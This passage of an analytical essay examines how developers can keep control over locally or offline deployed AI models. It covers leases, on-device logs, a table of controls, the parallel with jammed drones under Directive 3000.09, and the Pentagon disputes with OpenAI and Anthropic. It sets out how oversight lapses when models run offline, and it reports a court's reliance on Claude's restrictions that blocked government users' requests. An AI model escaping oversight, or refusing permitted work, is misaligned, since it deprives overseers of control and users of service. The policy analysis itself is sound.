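Once the key has arrived, the sealed area can run the model without contacting the server again, so attestation alone lets the developer control only whether the model starts. A lease adds an expiry date, after which the approved software stops unless the server has renewed the lease. Companies already license ordinary software this way. For example, a Windows computer that an organisation activates through its own server normally has to contact that server at least once every 180 days.

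Suppose a developer grants a 30-day lease on March 1, and the customer disconnects the machine that evening. On March 2 the developer learns that the customer is planning a crime and cancels the lease. The cancellation cannot reach the machine, so the model keeps working until March 31. At 25 tokens a second, it could write about 65 million tokens over the 30 days.

Suppose instead that the customer is an honest scientist who leaves the same day on a 45-day voyage without an internet connection. The model stops on March 31, leaving the scientist without it for the last 15 days. A 7-day lease would limit the criminal to a week but leave the scientist without the model for 38 days. The software can't tell the two customers apart under either lease, because it can detect only that it has not connected to the server. The developer could give longer leases to customers it has vetted, but this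 requires the same identity checks as a hosted service.

A lease also needs a clock that the user cannot turn back. If the software relied on the computer's ordinary date setting, the user could make the lease last forever. The approved software could use a protected clock or ask for a new key after every restart. With the second option, a power cut on the ship would stop the model until the software received a new key.

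The developer could limit a lease by amount of use as well as by time. A lease that expired after 10 million tokens would allow about 20,000 answers of 500 tokens each. This would work as a rate limit offline, provided the counter survived a restart.

The customers who most want an isolated deployment may refuse a lease, because it would schedule the kind of shutdown that worried the appeals court in Anthropic's case. Private users could avoid a lease by choosing an open-weight model.

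### Logs on the device and Apple's photo-scanning plan

A device can log prompts and answers and send the log later, though an offline device sends nothing until it reconnects. If each entry includes a hash of the one before, an auditor who holds a recent hash can tell whether someone has altered an earlier entry. A bank could use such a log to review how its staff use a local model. But a user who controls the machine can delete the whole log or run the model in a program that keeps none.

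Uploading logs raises an objection that Apple faced in 2021 over a plan that did not involve language models. That August, it announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would compare a fingerprint of each photo with fingerprints of images that child-protection organisations had identified, and attach the encrypted result to the upload. Apple could open the results only after an account had about 30 matches, and its staff would then review the images and report confirmed cases. Apple estimated that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year.

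Apple argued that scanning photos on the phone was more private than scanning everyone's photos on its servers, because it would learn nothing about accounts below the threshold. Child-protection groups welcomed the plan. Critics objected that a phone should not search its owner's files on behalf of someone else, and that governments could press Apple to add other images, such as political ones. Apple said it would refuse. But a later update could have made the system look for other images or scan photos that were not being uploaded to iCloud. Within weeks, researchers also found unrelated images with the same fingerprint, although Apple said they had tested an earlier version. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

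Scanning language-model conversations would be harder to defend than Apple's system, which would have looked for copies of particular images. No list can contain every harmful request, so a phone would need a classifier, which would make more mistakes than image matching. At the compressed Llama Guard's false-positive rate of 8 per cent, someone who had 400 harmless exchanges in a month would trigger about 32 false alarms, enough to pass a threshold of 30. The classifier would also repeatedly flag the same people by mistake, such as a nurse who asks about overdoses or a novelist who writes about murder.

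An app could reveal less about its users by sending only totals, such as how often its filter blocked something. California's rules will similarly require companion chatbot operators to report how many times they referred users to crisis services. Totals could help a vendor notice a faulty filter, but they would not identify anyone misusing the model.

### Which controls survive without the provider

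Ansari found that fifteen of the twenty controls already have a commercial basis at major providers, including usage records, filters, rate limits and off-switches. Thirteen are adequate against a user with few resources, but none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, mainly because such a state does not need the platform the controls depend on. A second person independently rated seven of the controls for readiness and agreed exactly on five, so some ratings are open to dispute.

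Ansari covers large commercial providers and does not rate local deployment separately, but the same reasoning applies to it. Ansari treats running a model outside a provider's platform as one of a state's main advantages, and open-weight models give that advantage to anyone with a suitable laptop. The table extends Ansari's categories to two local cases.

| Control | Open-weight model on the user's own machine | Encrypted model in a sealed area, offline |
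|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Kept only if the user allows it | Kept inside, delivered on reconnection |
| Identity checks | None | When the developer issues or renews the key |
| Attestation | Nobody has to ask for a report | Before the key arrives |
| Tests of the model's abilities | Before release, and on public copies | Before delivery |
| Filters | Until the user removes them | In the version the customer received |
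| Rate limits | Speed of the hardware | A fixed allowance of tokens |
| Limits on an agent's actions | If someone else administers the machine | If someone else administers the machine |
| Off-switch | None beyond the machine itself | Expiry of the lease |

Tests before release do best in both columns because they do not depend on the user's cooperation. However, they cover only the version the developer tested. Ansari rates reports of such tests as adequate against people who modify a model, but marks the rating as doubtful because those people could choose not to rerun the tests.

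For open-weight models with no connection to any platform, Ansari falls back on governing the hardware, such as by building controls into chips. Like limits on chip sales, these controls would do little about models that run on home computers.

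## Comparison with weapons that lose their communications link

An offline computer cannot receive notice that its lease has been cancelled, just as a drone that has lost radio contact cannot receive a command to stop. Both continue with the instructions they already have. Armed forces have had to write rules for this situation. In 2026 the Pentagon also had to settle how much control a model's provider should keep over military use.

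### How jamming cuts the link

A remotely operated drone sends video to its operator and receives commands by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies so that the drone cannot pick out the commands. Cutting an opponent's links this way is called communications denial.

A jammer near the target has an advantage because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance they travel. With similar antennas and no obstacles:

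*noise ÷ command signal at the drone ≈ (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (operator's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²*

Suppose an operator 10 km from a drone and a jammer 1 km from it transmit at the same power. The jammer's noise reaches the drone with 100 times the power of the operator's commands. Operators can resist some jamming by switching frequencies rapidly or using directional antennas, but the problem gets worse as the drone approaches its target, when the operator most needs to be able to call off an attack.

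Designers can replace the radio with a long fibre-optic cable that the drone unreels behind it, though the cable limits the drone's range and can snag. Otherwise they have to decide beforehand what the drone will do if it loses its link. It could land, fly home, circle until the link returns, continue towards a target the operator has already chosen, or look for a target itself. Flying home is safer for bystanders, but it lets anyone with a jammer defeat the weapon. Designers therefore have a strong reason to let the drone make more decisions itself.

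### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09. The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that they would not select and attack new targets by themselves when communications were "degraded or lost". Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected.

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits that sentence. Its nearest requirement is that a weapon complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. A jammed weapon cannot get that input, so it would have to end the attack if it could not stay within its limits. Losing the link does not trigger the requirement by itself, so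 a weapon that is still within its limits may carry on.

The directive has different rules for drones that start choosing their own targets. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new definition drops the word "human" before "operator", but the directive defines an operator as a person. Weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes also count. A drone that switches to finding its own targets when jammed would therefore normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need.

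The practical change since 2012 may be small. Breaking Defense reported that the rewrite clarified the policy without imposing major new limits on autonomous weapons. But designers now have to work out the answer from several definitions, whereas the old policy gave the rule in one sentence.

Some supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against equipment, such as incoming missiles, do not need the senior review. To count as supervised, a weapon must be designed to let operators stop an attack even if the weapon fails, and the directive lists jamming among the causes of failure. A strict reading would disqualify a weapon whose stop command can be jammed, but the directive does not say this explicitly, so officials could read it more loosely.

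More generally, the directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment before launch, so the standard does not guarantee that anyone can stop the weapon afterwards.

### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only arrangement that excludes "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as one on board a drone. OpenAI says it excluded them because the military could use models on those devices for autonomous lethal weapons. Serving the models from the cloud also lets OpenAI run and update its own filters to check whether the department respects the company's limits.

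A weapon that must keep working through jamming needs its model on board, because a model in a data centre cannot guide it once the link fails. The provider's control over a remote model depends on the same link. OpenAI keeps that control by making its models unusable by a weapon that has lost its link.

OpenAI claims that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment. This claim is less convincing for a weapon that stays connected, since a model in the cloud could in principle choose targets and send them to drones. OpenAI has to rely on its filters, its contract and its security-cleared staff to prevent this.

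The contract may add little to existing law and policy. It bars using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites, calls for appropriate human judgment and lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to today's laws and policies even if they later change. That would protect against a weaker directive but wouldn't make the current one stricter. The exclusion of edge devices is probably the firmer limit, although the public has only OpenAI's description of the arrangement.

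### What the Pentagon feared from Anthropic

Jamming takes control of a weapon away from its operator, and the Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might also take control away from the military. In a memorandum of March 2, 2026, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

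Anthropic said it has no kill switch for Claude on the military's systems and cannot see the department's prompts, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had not rebutted its evidence. A deployed Claude model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot update it covertly because it has to train a complete new model to replace the old one. Cloud companies and the department then test the new model before the department approves it for use. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for all its customers in June 2026, but that model ran on servers the company controlled.

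Michael's memorandum also accused Anthropic of seeking an approval role in military operations. He later explained that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either of its two restrictions. Anthropic could not have enforced this technically, but an officer who obeyed the contract might have had to wait for the company's answer during a battle, or might have been unable to reach it at all. This was a better reason for concern than the supposed backdoor, although the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy.

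Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. OpenAI, which signed three days later, says it can block requests as they arrive, which would give it more technical power over military use than Anthropic had. The department's choice of supplier is therefore hard to explain by remote control alone. OpenAI had accepted use for "all lawful purposes", and the California court concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it.

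### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company brought two cases. The law in the California case covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. On August 27 the court ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the designation was unlawful.

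The case in Washington, No. 26-1049, concerned a 2018 law on supply chain security. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic argued that Congress had designed this law, too, to stop intentional sabotage by hostile actors. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit appeals court rejected that argument by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for its decision. According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), they relied partly on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

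ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, citing Anthropic's later petition, reports that the judges read "manipulate" in the 2018 law to include simply arranging or controlling something. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling. The two courts therefore disagreed more about whether the limits Anthropic had set before delivery were enough than about whether it could interfere remotely.

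That reasoning could apply to many suppliers. At a hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of this kind. The majority's best answer is that Anthropic, unlike its rivals, had refused terms the department considered essential, so the department had a specific reason to expect unwanted limits.

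Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* indicates that she disagreed about the definition of a supply chain risk. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes the company's claim that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because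 it had reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. The September ruling stands in the meantime. It lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

### Jamming and civilian local use on five points

When a civilian runs a model locally, the provider loses its remote override. The table compares this with the jamming of a weapon's communications link, and lists an agent that runs offline with nobody present as a separate case.

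| | Jammed weapon | Person using a local model | Unattended offline agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses the override | Operator and commander | Model's provider | Provider, and the operator while away |
| Who keeps one | Nobody at a distance, though defenders may shoot the weapon down | Person at the machine | Anyone who can reach the machine |
| Chosen or imposed | Enemy imposes it | User chooses it | Operator chooses it, or a failed connection imposes it |
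| Whether it ends | When the link returns or the flight ends | Never for an open-weight model; on reconnection for a vendor-managed one | For the operator, on returning or reconnecting |
| Rule for the gap | Directive 3000.09 and the law of war, for US forces | Mostly laws on the user's conduct | The same laws, plus EU duties for high-risk uses from December 2027 |

Jamming a weapon's communications link takes control away from the person who launched it, whereas a local model leaves its user in control and shuts out the provider. The model is like an ordinary rifle, which the manufacturer cannot stop either. But rifle makers are not expected to supervise shooters, while providers of hosted models do supervise their users. Moving from a hosted model to a local one therefore removes an existing protection, which matters more for a model that can write attack code than for one that summarises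 messages.

Whether someone chose the loss of connection helps decide who is responsible for what follows, but it does little to show how dangerous the loss is to others. A user may choose to run a model without the provider's oversight, but the victim of a fraud planned with that model never agreed to it. Nobody chooses to have an enemy jam their drone, though a commander who sends one into known jamming has accepted that the link may fail.

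Loss of control lasts longer for open-weight models than for small drones, but its length matters mainly when the machine can keep doing damage the whole time. A small drone may fly for half an hour, so jamming can cut it off from its operator only briefly, yet it can kill someone in the first minute. The developer of an open-weight model never regains control of a downloaded copy, but a model that plans holidays can run for years without hurting anyone.

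Pentagon Directive 3000.09 gives American weapons designers a rule to follow before launch, and a private person who sets up a model at home has no equivalent. The contrast is limited, because the directive does not bind other armies and civilians remain subject to criminal law whatever software they use. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not cover an offline agent that the US military used for hacking.

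### Where the comparison holds

An ordinary user can close a local model without a network connection, while the operator of a jammed drone may be kilometres away with no video feed.

The stop control helps only if the user notices the problem. Someone who believes a wrong answer about a medicine has no reason to stop the model, and the harm comes later, when they act on the answer. The user can stop the model in the provider's place, but cannot find the same mistake in other people's conversations and correct it for everyone.

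A malicious user has the same stop control, but it protects nobody else because the user wants the harm to happen. The operator of a jammed weapon, by contrast, may urgently want to call off an attack on the wrong target. A malicious user's model is more like an enemy's weapon, which the defender never controlled. People defend against such a weapon by shooting it down or protecting its targets, and banks, network owners and the police can similarly block much of what a criminal does with a model's answers.

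Critics of local models could fairly reply that these defences act late. A hosted provider may refuse a request for attack code before the criminal has any, while a bank sees only the fraudulent payment. As with a decision to publish weights, this difference matters most when the criminal could not get the same help elsewhere.

The comparison works best for an agent that runs offline while its operator is away, because nobody can stop it in person or remotely. If the agent writes 25 tokens a second and needs 250 tokens for each action, it could take up to 360 actions an hour, or 21,600 over a 60-hour weekend. A real agent would take fewer because it also spends time reading and waiting, but it could still take many actions before anyone returned.

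The designers of such an agent could borrow the directive's rule about limits by letting the agent work only in certain folders, for a set time and up to a set number of actions. On reaching a limit, the agent would stop or wait for a person. The limits would again have to be in a separate program that the agent cannot edit, just as the directive calls for protection against tampering with a weapon.

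However, a weapon that loses its link still carries its means of harm, while an offline agent can reach little beyond its own computer. An agent is therefore most like such a weapon when it is offline, which is also when it can usually do the least harm.

Machines that move are an exception. A driverless tractor with a model on board, working alone in a remote field at night, could injure someone with nobody near enough to press its stop button. Its designers can make it stop whenever it loses contact, because the farmer would lose only a few hours' work. If an army's drones did the same, any enemy with a jammer could easily defeat them.
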